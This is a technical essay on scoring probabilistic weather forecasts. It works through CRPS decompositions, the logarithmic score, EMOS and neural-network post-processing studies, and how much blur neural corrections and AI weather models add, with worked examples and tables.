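A better CRPS doesn't reveal whether a forecast gained from calibration or from information. In 1973 Allan Murphy split the Brier score into parts that separate the two. Let $q_p$ be the frequency of the event on occasions when the forecaster states $p$, and $\bar q$ its overall frequency. Then

$$\mathrm{E}\,(p-x)^2=\bar q(1-\bar q)-\mathrm{E}\,(q_p-\bar q)^2+\mathrm{E}\,(p-q_p)^2.$$

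The first term is uncertainty, the expected score of climatology. The second is resolution, which grows when the forecaster distinguishes occasions with different risks. The third is called reliability, although it penalizes poor calibration.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) compares a forecaster with no resolution to one who correctly says 80% half the time and 20% the other half. The next table adds an overconfident version of the second forecaster, who says 95% instead of 80% and 5% instead of 20%.

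| Stated probability | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 95% or 5% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.1825 |

Bröcker showed that every strictly proper score for a finite number of outcomes splits in the same way, and the CRPS does too. In the $r=0.6$ example, uncertainty is 0.564 and the calibrated distribution has a resolution of $0.564-0.451=0.113$. The other forecasts based on the same information have exactly this resolution too, including both single values, because anyone who knew the history of these forecasts could turn each of them into the calibrated distribution. They differ only in the reliability term, which is 0.037 for the halved spread, 0.073 for the doubled spread, 0.187 for the damped value and 0.262 for the value with realistic activity. Damping changes calibration,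 not information. (Potential CRPS, a recent measure for single-valued forecasts, makes use of this.)

In this example, the resolution and reliability terms of the MSE are Murphy and Epstein's potential skill and conditional bias under different names.

Bröcker also warns that a proper score can rank a better-informed forecast below a worse-informed one if the better-informed forecast is badly calibrated. Suppose a neural network raises the correlation to 0.7. With the correct spread, its expected CRPS would be 0.403, better than the 0.451 of a calibrated linear correction. With twice the correct spread, its expected CRPS would be 0.468, worse than the linear correction's. A service that saw only the scores of 0.468 and 0.451 might discard the network, although halving its spread would make it the better forecast.

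*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) adds a term for available information that the forecaster did not use. If the data would support a correlation of 0.7, the linear correction with half its proper spread scores $0.488=0.037+0.048+0.403$. The first term is poor calibration, the second is unused information, and the third is what no forecaster with those data could avoid. Nobody knows the best possible forecast for real weather, so a service can estimate the unused-information term only by building a better model.

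The original split is also hard to calculate. It requires several occasions with the same forecast, but two predictive distributions for temperature are almost never identical. If every forecast is unique, each "frequency" is just the single outcome that followed, and the formula attributes the whole score to poor calibration. Grouping similar forecasts helps, but the result depends on the choice of groups. In *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023) instead estimate the calibrated forecasts with a regression whose only constraint is that the calibrated distribution may not shift towards lower values when the original shifts towards higher ones. This avoids arbitrary groups and never gives a negative term. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) notes that researchers agree on what the three terms mean but still dispute their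 exact form, so studies that report them should name the method.

### Tails and the logarithmic score

The main alternative to the CRPS is the logarithmic score, $-\log f(y)$, where $f(y)$ is the forecast density at the outcome. It is also strictly proper, but it ranks imperfect forecasts differently. In the $r=0.6$ example, its expected value is 1.20 for the calibrated distribution, 1.42 for climatology, 1.51 for the doubled spread and 2.00 for the halved spread. The CRPS ranks the last three in the opposite order. Single-value forecasts have no density, so the logarithmic score doesn't apply to them.

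The difference comes from the tails. For a normal forecast, the logarithmic score grows with the square of the outcome's distance from the centre, while the CRPS grows only in proportion to that distance. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 1 and the outcome moves from two to four standard deviations away, the CRPS rises by 2.0 and the logarithmic score by 6.0.

In the sea-level pressure study, Gneiting and Raftery found that the CRPS was best when the ensemble's spread was multiplied by 1.62, and the logarithmic score when it was multiplied by 2.41. They attribute the higher figure to occasions when the five members nearly agreed and the outcome was far from all of them. The multipliers that gave the right interval coverage fell in between, at 1.78 for the 50% interval and 2.11 for the 90% interval. No single multiplier calibrated the whole distribution, so the best multiplier under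 each score was a compromise.

Gneiting and Raftery consider the CRPS an attractive alternative because a few extreme cases affect it less. This can be a drawback for users who care about rare events. If a storm has a true probability of 1 in 1,000 and a forecaster always says 1 in 10,000, the expected Brier score rises by less than 0.1%, but the expected logarithmic score rises by about 18%. Since the CRPS is a sum of Brier scores, it also gives little weight to such errors.

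The logarithmic score and the CRPS also treat near misses differently. The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability close to the true value should count, which leads to the logarithmic score. Many meteorologists prefer to give credit for probability on nearby values, as the CRPS does. Because the CRPS measures nearness in degrees or hectopascals rather than kilometres, it does not remove the double penalty for a misplaced storm.

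### Measuring sharpness by itself

Researchers have developed many more tools for calibration than for sharpness. The usual measures of sharpness are interval width, variance and entropy (how evenly a distribution spreads its probability). Pic and colleagues describe another, the expected score of a forecast when outcomes are drawn from that forecast. For the CRPS, this is half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast.

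Syrjänen (2025), in *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models*, proposes a scale from 0, for equal probabilities on all possible outcomes, to 1, for certainty about one of them. Sort the probabilities of the $n$ outcomes from smallest to largest, as $p_{(1)}\le\dots\le p_{(n)}$. The measure is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{2j-n-1}{n-1}\,p_{(j)},$$

a rescaled version of the Gini coefficient that economists use for inequality of income. It rises whenever probability moves from a less likely outcome to a more likely one without changing their order.

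The formula ignores how far apart the outcomes are. If only the eleven whole degrees from −4°C to +6°C are possible, the earlier forecast of an even chance of −4°C or +6°C scores 0.9 on Syrjänen's measure, because it gives nine of the eleven values no probability. A forecast that gives all eleven the same probability scores 0. But the first forecast has a standard deviation of 5°C and the second only 3.2°C, so the second is sharper by standard deviation. The second is also sharper by the measure based on the CRPS, at 1.8°C against 2.5°C.

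Syrjänen prefers to ignore the distance between outcomes because sharpness should describe how firmly a forecaster commits to particular ones, and recommends using the new measure alongside variance or entropy. For post-processed temperatures, a measure in degrees seems more useful, because an error of ten degrees usually does more harm than an error of one. Syrjänen's measure could help identify forecasts with two separate peaks, which can be rather specific despite a large standard deviation.

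## Linear and neural post-processing compared by CRPS, 2005 to 2026

A linear correction that produces a full forecast distribution has been available since 2005, and a neural network that produces the same kind of distribution has been available since 2018. The CRPS can therefore rank the two without favouring the more heavily damped one. The network usually scores better at weather stations, but most of its advantage over the simplest linear method comes from extra predictors and station-specific corrections, which a linear method can also use.

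### Ensemble model output statistics

Model Output Statistics turns a model's output into a single corrected value. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, extended the idea to a full distribution. For an ensemble with members $X_1,\dots,X_m$ and variance $S^2$, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) issues the normal distribution

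$$N\bigl(a+b_1X_1+\dots+b_mX_m,\;\;c+d\,S^2\bigr).$$

The predicted mean is an ordinary multiple regression. The variance grows with the spread of the members, and $c$ adds uncertainty that the ensemble does not capture. If the members are interchangeable, as ECMWF's are, the predicted mean depends only on the ensemble mean. A numerical search finds the coefficients that give the lowest average CRPS over recent forecasts.

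For example, in the EMOS forecast for Hope Airport in British Columbia on 25 May 2000, the five weights added up to 0.88, so EMOS shrank any pressure anomaly shared by all the members by 12%. The estimate of $d$ was zero to two decimals because spread had predicted error poorly over the previous weeks. The standard deviation was therefore $\sqrt{5.74}=2.4$ hPa, regardless of the ensemble spread. The resulting two-thirds interval was 4.6 hPa wide, while the five members covered a range of 13.1 hPa.

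Gneiting and colleagues tested EMOS on two-day forecasts for the Pacific Northwest on 39 days in spring 2000, refitting it each day to the 40 most recent forecasts. The results for sea-level pressure follow.

| Forecast | CRPS (hPa) | Outcomes inside the 66.7% interval | Average width (hPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 3.32 | 67.0% | 11.83 |
| Raw ensemble | 1.61 | 53.9% | 3.93 |
| Each member corrected by its own regression | 1.66 | 40.7% | 2.77 |
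| EMOS | 1.39 | 65.9% | 4.71 |

The third row shows how RMSE alone can mislead. Correcting each member separately lowered the RMSE of the ensemble mean from 2.73 to 2.69 hPa but made the CRPS worse. Each regression pulled its member towards the long-term average, so the members bunched together and the ensemble became more overconfident.

Gneiting and colleagues also fitted the same equations by maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimising the logarithmic score. Fitting by CRPS instead made temperature intervals 8% narrower (5.43°C against 5.92°C) and lowered coverage from 72.7% to 68.6%, closer to the intended 66.7%. The two versions differed in CRPS by only 0.6%. The CRPS is very flat near its minimum, so interval width can change noticeably with hardly any effect on the score.

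### The distributional regression network

Rasp and Lerch (2018), in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, kept the normal distribution and the fitting by CRPS, but replaced the two linear equations with a neural network. Their distributional regression network takes predictors $x_1,\dots,x_p$ and first computes a layer of hidden values,

$$h_k=\max\Bigl(0,\;w_{k0}+\sum_j w_{kj}\,x_j\Bigr).$$

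The mean and standard deviation of the forecast are weighted sums of these hidden values. Without the hidden layer, they would be weighted sums of the predictors, and the model would be almost the same as EMOS.

The predictors include the ensemble mean and spread of 18 quantities, such as cloud cover, humidity and soil moisture, along with the altitude and position of each station. The network also learns two numbers for each station, called an embedding, to represent local differences. Rasp and Lerch trained ten networks from different random starting points and averaged their outputs.

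A made-up example shows what the hidden layer adds. Suppose the raw forecast is 2°C too warm at a valley station on clear nights but correct on cloudy nights, and always correct at a hilltop station. Let $x_1$ be 1 in the valley and 0 on the hill, and let $x_2$ be 1 under cloud and 0 under a clear sky. The hidden value $\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)$ is 1 only on clear nights in the valley, so subtracting twice that value corrects the forecast exactly.

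A single linear equation for both stations can only add one fixed amount for the valley and another for cloud. If the four situations are equally common, its best corrections by squared error are these:

| Situation | Correction needed (°C) | Best single linear equation (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Valley, clear | −2 | −1.5 |
| Valley, cloudy | 0 | −0.5 |
| Hill, clear | 0 | −0.5 |
| Hill, cloudy | 0 | +0.5 |

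A single linear equation for both stations is wrong by half a degree every time. A network can be exactly right, but so can two linear equations, one for each station. A network that beats one linear equation for a whole country may therefore be correcting only errors that separate station equations would also correct.

### Extra predictors and non-linearity in 2018

Rasp and Lerch applied their network to two-day temperature forecasts from ECMWF's ensemble at about 500 German stations. They trained it on data from 2007 to 2015 and tested it on about 182,000 forecasts from 2016. One of their benchmarks was boosted EMOS, which starts with all coefficients at zero and repeatedly adjusts whichever one helps most. Stopping this process early keeps a linear equation with many predictors from fitting noise.

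| Method | Predictors | CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | – | 1.16 |
| EMOS, one equation for all stations | Temperature | 1.00 |
| EMOS, one equation per station | Temperature | 0.90 |
| Boosted EMOS, one equation per station | Many | 0.80 |
| Network without hidden layer | Temperature | 1.01 |
| Network without hidden layer | Many, plus embeddings | 0.87 |
| Network with hidden layer | Many, plus embeddings | 0.78 |

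In the last three rows, extra predictors and embeddings lowered the CRPS by 0.14°C in a purely linear network, and adding a hidden layer lowered it by another 0.09°C. About 60% of the gain therefore did not require non-linearity, but this split depends on the order in which the changes are made. With temperature as the only input, a hidden layer brought no improvement, so the layer helps by combining predictors.

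Even the 0.09°C difference overstates the benefit of non-linearity. In a network without a hidden layer, an embedding can only shift a station's mean and standard deviation by fixed amounts. Boosted EMOS, which also has no hidden layer, gives each station its own slopes as well, and it reached a CRPS of 0.80°C. The full network improved on that by only 0.02°C, or between 2% and 3%. It was significantly better than boosted EMOS at 30% of stations and significantly worse at no more than 2%.

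With only one year of training data, the network scored 0.82 and boosted EMOS 0.85. Both improved with longer records, and boosted EMOS improved slightly more. Rasp and Lerch took the improvement as a sign that complex, non-linear models make the best use of longer records. But boosted EMOS is linear in its predictors, so the number of coefficients to estimate seems a likelier explanation than non-linearity.

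Post-processing also largely repaired the ensemble's overconfidence. The ratio of spread to error was 0.51 in the raw ensemble and 0.95 afterwards.

### Wind gusts at 175 stations

These results covered one variable, one lead time and a few methods. Schulz and Lerch (2021), in *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, compared eight methods on a harder variable. They used forecasts up to 21 hours ahead from the German weather service's 20-member ensemble, with a grid spacing of 2.8 km. They trained on data from December 2010 through 2015 and tested on 2016. The three post-processing methods below all produce a logistic distribution cut off at zero, since gust speeds can't be negative. The intended coverage is 90.5%.

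| Forecast | CRPS (m/s) | RMSE (m/s) | Coverage | Interval width (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.33 | 2.16 | 47.9% | 2.85 |
| EMOS | 0.95 | 1.80 | 92.5% | 5.94 |
| Boosted EMOS | 0.88 | 1.69 | 91.0% | 5.24 |
| Distributional regression network | 0.84 | 1.61 | 91.5% | 5.05 |

The network's CRPS was 0.11 m/s lower than that of EMOS, and boosted EMOS closed 0.07 m/s of that gap using linear equations and extra predictors. The remaining 0.04 m/s can't be attributed to non-linearity alone, because Schulz and Lerch trained one network on all stations together but fitted boosted EMOS separately at each station, which gave the network far more data for each of its weights. The network was significantly better than boosted EMOS in 84% of the combinations of station and lead time, and significantly worse in 3%. Some kind of neural network had the best score at 162 of the 175 stations.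 Most of the other 13 were on the coast or in the mountains, where a model fitted to one place may capture unusual errors better.

Schulz and Lerch attribute the gain mainly to sharpness, and the network's intervals were 15% narrower than those of EMOS. But its RMSE was also 11% lower, and coverage stayed slightly above the intended level. Because the network centred its distributions better, they could be narrower without coverage falling below that level.

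The raw ensemble was no better than climatology at forecasting gusts above 25 m/s, but every post-processing method kept some skill at all the thresholds that matter for warnings. Their skill declined above 30 m/s, and boosted EMOS was among the methods that lost the most.

### Stations outside the training data

If much of the network's advantage comes from station-specific information, that advantage should shrink at stations outside its training data. *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (Lakatos, 2026) tests this using two-day ECMWF forecasts for Germany, with about 30% of the stations held back (30 of 99 for temperature and 53 of 182 for wind speed). Each type of method had a small predictor set (the mean and spread of the forecast variable) and a large one (more than 40 predictors). At a held-back station, the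 station-by-station version of EMOS used the equation from the most similar training station.

The table gives CRPS in °C for temperature and m/s for wind. The transformer is a neural network that post-processes the forecast at each station using information from all the others.

| Method | Temperature, training stations | Temperature, new stations | Wind, training stations | Wind, new stations |
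|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.141 | 1.102 | 0.986 | 0.966 |
| **Small predictor set** | | | | |
| EMOS, one equation | 0.992 | 0.971 | 0.865 | 0.841 |
| EMOS, per station | 0.858 | 1.040 | 0.625 | 1.074 |
| Distributional regression network | 1.006 | 0.996 | 0.855 | 0.841 |
| **Large predictor set** | | | | |
| Boosted EMOS, one equation | 0.894 | 0.889 | 0.806 | 0.769 |
| Boosted EMOS, per station | 0.782 | 1.066 | 0.595 | 1.204 |
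| Distributional regression network | 0.790 | 0.874 | 0.604 | 0.827 |
| Transformer | 0.760 | 0.869 | 0.574 | 0.840 |

With the small set, the distributional regression network did about as well as a single linear equation, which matches the 2018 finding. With the large set, the network's CRPS was 0.104°C lower than the single equation's at the training stations, but separate equations for each station did slightly better still. At new stations, the network's CRPS was only 0.015°C lower than the single equation's. For wind, the single equation's CRPS was 7% lower than the network's.

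The large predictor set includes latitude, longitude and altitude, which together identify each training station. The network probably used them to learn local corrections that did not apply elsewhere. Station-by-station EMOS failed at new stations for the same reason, and its wind forecasts there were worse than the raw ensemble's.

The network was also less well calibrated at new stations. Its temperature intervals were about as wide there as at training stations (5.7°C and 5.9°C), but their coverage fell from 95.5% to 92.7%, against an intended 96.1%. At the training stations, boosted EMOS's intervals were too wide, at 7.0°C, and contained 98.3% of outcomes. Its CRPS was still marginally better than that of the distributional regression network, and narrowing its distributions might well extend its lead.

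Even where the linear and neural methods scored about the same, their forecasts contained somewhat different information. Lakatos averaged the distributions from station-by-station boosted EMOS and the transformer, with weights chosen from recent forecasts. At the training stations, this lowered the CRPS for temperature to 0.734, from 0.782 for EMOS alone and 0.760 for the transformer alone.

### A penalty for wide intervals

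Baran and Mihalina (2026), in *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, tried to make distributional regression networks sharper by changing the score used in training. They were concerned that post-processing widens prediction intervals so much. They also noted that training can settle in a local minimum, where small changes to the weights no longer help although better weights exist elsewhere. A push towards narrow intervals, they reasoned, might force the network to find a better mean. They therefore minimised

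$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)+\alpha\,w(F),$$

where $w(F)$ is the width of the central 96.2% interval and $\alpha=0.006$. For a normal distribution, $w$ is 4.14 times the standard deviation.

The data were ECMWF temperature forecasts for 122 stations in Austria, Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands, at six-hour steps up to five days ahead. Baran and Mihalina trained five networks with and without the penalty and tested them on 2018 data. They trained four on data from 2017 and retrained the fifth every day on the latest 40 days. Each cell in the table gives the result without the penalty and then with it.

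| Network | Interval width (°C) | Coverage | CRPS in testing (°C) | CRPS in training (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, all stations | 6.98 → 6.11 | 93.6% → 91.4% | 1.0198 → 0.9931 | 0.9445 → 0.9171 |
| Larger, all stations | 6.61 → 5.96 | 94.4% → 92.2% | 0.9485 → 0.9429 | 0.8558 → 0.8411 |
| One per lead time | 6.63 → 6.09 | 94.1% → 92.2% | 0.9645 → 0.9642 | 0.8244 → 0.8247 |
| Retrained daily | 7.87 → 7.08 | 96.2% → 94.5% | 1.0092 → 1.0036 | 0.9511 → 0.9440 |
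| One per station | 6.56 → 6.00 | 93.6% → 91.7% | 0.9570 → 0.9563 | 0.8910 → 0.8868 |

The intervals became 8.2% to 12.5% narrower, and the mean CRPS on the test data did not get worse for any network. This looks like a gain in sharpness with no loss elsewhere, which is puzzling because the CRPS already rewards sharpness.

With the penalty, the score is no longer proper. Suppose a forecaster knows the correct normal distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma$, but may state a different standard deviation $s$. Adding the penalty to the expected CRPS of a normal forecast and setting the derivative to zero gives

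$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}-4.14\,\alpha.$$

With $\alpha=0.006$, the solution is $s=0.917\,\sigma$, so even a perfect forecaster would understate the standard deviation by 8%. The expected CRPS would rise by only 0.2%, and coverage would fall from 96.2% to 94.2%.

The networks' coverage fell by 1.7 to 2.2 percentage points, close to the 1.9 points calculated for a perfect forecaster. The penalty alone can therefore explain most of the narrowing. The narrowing also moved four of the five networks further from calibration, since their intervals already contained too few outcomes. For the larger network trained on all stations, the share of outcomes outside the interval rose from 5.6% to 7.8%, about twice the intended 3.8%. Baran and Mihalina acknowledge the loss of coverage and suggest that better settings might prevent it. But any positive $\alpha$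 would make a correct normal distribution too narrow.

CRPS improved slightly with the penalty, although the calculation predicts a slight deterioration. Imperfect fitting could well explain the difference. Four of the five networks had a lower CRPS on the training data with the penalty than without it, so ordinary training had evidently not found the weights that minimize training CRPS. This was partly by design, because Baran and Mihalina ended training once the score on held-back data stopped improving.

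The evidence that the penalty improved the means is weaker. The means moved by 0.10°C to 0.25°C on average, but test RMSE fell by less than 0.3% in four of the networks. It fell by 2.8% in the network retrained daily. The small network had the largest improvement in CRPS, 2.6%, but its RMSE hardly changed, so that gain probably came from changes in the stated spread.

Narrowing a forecast distribution can improve its CRPS even when its 90% interval is already too narrow. When Gneiting and Raftery multiplied an ensemble's spread by different constants, the constant with the best CRPS was smaller than the one that gave the 90% interval its proper coverage. This can happen when large errors are more common than under a normal distribution.

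A useful control would be to multiply all the standard deviations from the unpenalised network by one constant, chosen to minimise CRPS on the training data. If that matched the penalised network's scores, the penalty would be an indirect way of making a one-parameter correction. The study also has no EMOS baseline, so we can't tell from its results whether neural post-processing beats linear.

### Correcting AI ensembles

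In all these studies the ensemble came from a physics-based model. In July 2025 ECMWF began running AIFS-CRPS, an AI ensemble it had trained with a version of the CRPS, alongside its physics-based one. Kocsis and Baran (*AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, 2026) compared the two ensembles' wind speed forecasts at 9,246 stations around the world, up to 15 days ahead. They corrected both with EMOS and with quantile regression, which estimates each percentile separately. Each correction used data from the previous 60 days, which left 79 days in autumn 2025 for testing.

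Before correction, the AI ensemble's CRPS was about 4% worse than the physics-based ensemble's at every lead time. But both did worse than a climatology made from the latest 50 observations at each station, so both were badly calibrated. After correction with EMOS, both beat climatology up to day 11. The physics-based ensemble was significantly better only up to day 4 and at day 15. From day 5 to day 12 the AI ensemble was slightly better, though not significantly. The corrected forecasts had almost the same coverage and similar interval widths.

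Correction therefore removed most of the gap without clearly reversing the ranking. Kocsis and Baran suggest that the raw gap may partly reflect grid spacing, which is about 9 km in the physics-based model and 30 km in the AI model. A coarse grid misrepresents the terrain around a station in much the same way every day, which causes errors that a local regression can remove. The corrected scores are thus a better guide to how well each ensemble predicts the weather, apart from such local errors. The raw scores remain relevant for users who have no past observations to correct with. Kocsis and Baran did not try a distributional regression network because the test period was too short for methods that need long records.

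Results from Britain also depend on lead time. Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, compared AIFS-CRPS with the Met Office's high-resolution physics-based ensemble for temperature from November 2024 to January 2025. The Met Office ensemble had the better CRPS up to day 4, and the AI ensemble did at day 5. Calibrating with EMOS improved the AI ensemble about as much as it did physics-based ensembles. A blend with 80% of the weight on the better model beat both at every lead time. However, the researchers chose the better model using scores from the test period, which gives the blend a small advantage that a real forecaster would not have.

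Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, studied the single-valued version of ECMWF's AI model at 569 Australian stations. They applied the Bureau of Meteorology's existing correction system with its settings unchanged, and accuracy improved about as much as it did for physics-based forecasts. After correction, the AI model was clearly more accurate than ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast for temperature and dew point beyond the first few days. The correction also gave the AI model's smooth temperature maps about as much detail as the physics-based maps. Much of that detail follows the terrain, which is the same every day, so it isn't evidence that the model predicts small weather systems any better.

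Neural post-processing doesn't always do better on AI forecasts either. Trotta and colleagues describe work by Bülte and colleagues, who turned single forecasts from the AI model Pangu-Weather into distributions. A distributional regression network with additional predictors had no significant advantage over a simpler method without a neural network. This may be because Bülte and colleagues used gridded analyses as the truth instead of station observations. Analyses have fewer of the local quirks that extra predictors and embeddings help to correct at stations.

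## Blur in neural post-processing and AI weather models, 2022 and 2023

From 2022, developers increasingly used neural networks to correct or produce whole global maps, often with a single value at each grid point, and scored the maps by RMSE and ACC. Damping became a problem again, and a harder one than with early MOS, because a network can damp the forecast more in some places and at some times than others.

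### How a network can raise anomaly correlation

A linear correction with one positive slope for the whole map leaves ACC unchanged, but a network can vary the damping by place, scale (as in the earlier two-scale example) and weather situation. It can therefore raise ACC by smoothing, adding real information, or both.

This explains two statements that seem to conflict. Bonavita and Geer wrote in 2025 that forecast activity does not affect ACC. In *Separating the signal from the noise* (2026), they wrote that smoothing can generally improve both RMSE and ACC, even when it makes the forecast unrealistic. The first statement applies to damping the whole map equally, and the second to selective smoothing.

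Suppose that each day half of the map has settled weather, where the correlation between forecast and outcome is 0.9, and the other half has unsettled weather, where it is 0.3. Each place is settled on half of all days, and forecast and outcome both have a variance of 1 everywhere. The ACC of the raw forecast is then the average of the two correlations, 0.6.

Suppose a network uses the forecast humidity and wind to detect unsettled weather, and multiplies the anomalies by 0.9 in settled areas and 0.3 in unsettled ones. The covariance with the outcome becomes $(0.9\times0.9+0.3\times0.3)/2=0.45$, the activity becomes $\sqrt{0.45}=0.67$, and ACC rises to $0.45/0.67=0.67$.

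| Correction | Activity | ACC | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| All anomalies multiplied by 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Damping by weather situation | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Unsettled weather predicted better (correlation 0.44), no damping | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Unsettled weather predicted better, damping by situation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Damping by situation raises ACC exactly as much as a real improvement in predicting unsettled weather, and it gives a lower MSE. Of the measures in the table, only activity shows that the two corrections work differently. A linear correction with a separate slope at each place could not reproduce the damping by situation, because every place is settled half the time and the best fixed slope is therefore 0.6 everywhere.

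This kind of damping is somewhat useful because it shows users where the forecast is trustworthy. But it doesn't place any storm more accurately, and it weakens storms most where the weather is unsettled.

Non-linear methods don't always smooth forecasts more than linear ones. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which Krasnopolsky and Lin used a small neural network to combine several models' 24-hour rain forecasts for the United States. The network scored only slightly better than a plain average of the models' forecasts, but it produced significantly sharper rain features and fewer false alarms.

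### The Google–NOAA study

In March 2023, Agrawal and colleagues, from Google and NOAA, reported a pilot study of global neural post-processing. They corrected forecasts from the American Global Forecast System (GFS) on a 0.25° grid, for lead times from six hours to seven days. One model handled 173 variables together, including temperature, wind, humidity and geopotential height at many levels.

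The network learned to predict the GFS forecast's error, defined as the forecast minus the American analysis for the same time. Its inputs were the forecast, the analysis at the start of the forecast, the location, the sun's position and a weighted average of past errors. The researchers trained it on data from 2019 and 2020 and tested it on 2021. NOAA upgraded the GFS during both periods, so the test also showed whether the corrections still worked after a model change.

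They tried two networks. One was a UNet, which combines information from neighbouring grid points, with 82 million parameters. The other had 576,000 parameters and processed each grid point separately. The small network was as accurate as the UNet, so they reported its results. This is a little surprising, because blurring alone can lower RMSE and only the UNet could average neighbouring values. Two years of data may have been too little to train such a large network.

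A single network for the whole globe also did worse than three separate ones for the tropics and the two extratropical zones. GFS errors are much larger outside the tropics, so the single network mainly corrected those and corrected the tropics less.

The comparison included three simple methods:

- a linear correction modelled on MOS, which used past errors and climatology at each grid point
- subtraction of the weighted average of past errors
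- a Gaussian blur, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its surroundings.

The table gives the network's approximate improvement over the raw GFS forecast, for lead times up to seven days.

| Variable | Reduction in RMSE |
|---|---|
| Geopotential height at 500 hPa | 7.6% |
| Temperature at 850 hPa | 12% |
| Wind components at 850 hPa | 14% |
| Precipitable water | 12.5% |
| Relative humidity | 13.8% |
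| Surface pressure | 7% |

These percentages don't measure the benefit of non-linearity, because they compare the network with an uncorrected forecast. Uniform damping could produce gains of the same size. For an unbiased forecast with realistic activity, ideal damping multiplies the MSE by

$$\frac{1-r^2}{2(1-r)}=\frac{1+r}{2}.$$

RMSE therefore falls by 7.6% if $r$ is 0.71, by 12% if it is 0.55 and by 14% if it is 0.48. Such correlations are plausible for forecasts a week ahead.

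The network's ACC results were weaker, with small improvements for temperature and wind and none for geopotential height. If ACC doesn't change, the earlier decomposition of MSE shows that the error can be reduced only by removing a bias in the map average or adjusting the activity. A linear correction with one slope and one constant can do both. The scores for geopotential height are therefore no evidence that the network did anything such a correction could not. For temperature and wind, the small gains in ACC could come from better predictions, selective damping or the removal of local biases. The linear baseline could also remove local biases, since it treated each grid point separately.

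Agrawal and colleagues noticed slight blurring in individual maps. The reported network processed each grid point separately, so it must have removed detail by pulling unusual values towards more ordinary ones, rather than by averaging neighbouring values as a Gaussian blur does. For example, a forecast might have a narrow band of moist air with 30 kg/m² of precipitable water and 20 kg/m² on either side. If the analysis averages 26 kg/m² when the forecast is 30, the network lowers the band to 26, making its edges less steep. Agrawal and colleagues describe the same effect in their conclusion, warning that training on MSE cuts off extremes and spreads out sharp gradients.

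The researchers also tried other loss functions (the quantities a network is trained to minimise): the mean absolute error, a similar function that is less sensitive to outliers than MSE, a measure that mimics correlation, and the fractions skill score. Over the whole globe, the results did not differ significantly from those with MSE, which fits the theory for most of these functions. Absolute error favours the median, which is often close to the mean for variables such as temperature, and correlation favours the same relative damping of large and small scales as MSE does. The fractions skill score gives more credit for near misses, but a network that processes one point at a time may have little scope to use that.

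The study used no probabilistic score, so its results don't show whether any gain came from better information or better calibration. A fairer test would have converted the outputs of both the linear correction and the network into probability distributions and compared them by CRPS.

One of its recommendations was to correct each ensemble member separately instead of predicting a smooth mean. This can make the members bunch together, as it did when Gneiting and colleagues corrected pressure forecasts with separate regressions. Inoue and Kawabata (2025) later tried this approach in *CNN-based Surface Temperature Forecasts with Ensemble Numerical Weather Prediction*, using a neural network to correct temperature forecasts for central Japan from all 51 members of Japan's global ensemble. The ensemble's CRPS fell by 47%. The RMSE of the ensemble mean fell by about 1.2°C, while the spread fell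 by only 0.1°C to 0.2°C, so bunching was a minor problem. Much of the original error probably came from a 40 km grid that misrepresents the mountains in the same way every day, and a network can remove such errors without pulling the members together.

Inoue and Kawabata also compared linear and non-linear corrections of one Japanese global model. The neural network reduced the model's RMSE by 39%, and the Kalman filter, a regularly updated linear regression, reduced it by 29%. However, the network had trained on the same kind of gridded temperatures used as the truth, while the Kalman filter corrected forecasts at stations and then spread the corrections over the grid.

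### Measuring blur with the log spectral distance

To measure how much detail their corrections had removed from the Storm Darcy forecast of precipitable water, Agrawal and colleagues compared the power spectrum of each map with that of the analysis. Apart from an adjustment for bias, their method averages the difference in log power over all wavelengths:

$$D(f,o)=\overline{\log P_f-\log P_o},$$

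where $P_f$ and $P_o$ are the power in the forecast and the analysis at a given wavelength. They then divided $D$ by its value for a map blurred with a Gaussian filter of standard deviation 1. The result is their calibrated log spectral distance score. It is zero for a map with the same spectrum as the analysis, positive for a blurrier map and negative for a sharper one.

| Forecast for Storm Darcy | Reduction in RMSE (kg/m²) | Log spectral distance score |
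|---|---|---|
| Raw GFS | – | 0.026 |
| Network | 0.28 | 0.577 |
| Gaussian blur, standard deviation 2 | 0.10 | 0.882 |

The network reduced the error more than the Gaussian blur did and lost less detail, which suggests that blurring doesn't explain all of the network's improvement. But the researchers had not chosen the width of the Gaussian blur to minimise RMSE, and a better width might have reduced the difference in error.

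The score's printed formula differs from its written description. According to the description, a score of 1 means as much blur as a Gaussian filter of standard deviation 1 would add to the analysis. Such a filter lowers log power in proportion to the square of its standard deviation, so a filter twice as wide should score about 4, not the reported 0.882. The formula instead divides by the distance for a blurred version of the forecast itself. If that forecast already has a blur of standard deviation 2, blurring it again with standard deviation 1 brings the sum of the squares to 5, and the score should be about $4/5=0.8$, close to the reported value.

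If the researchers used the printed formula, a blurred map can't score above 1, and heavily blurred maps all score close to 1. The network's score of 0.577 would then correspond to a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of about 1.2. The three forecasts rank in the same order under either definition.

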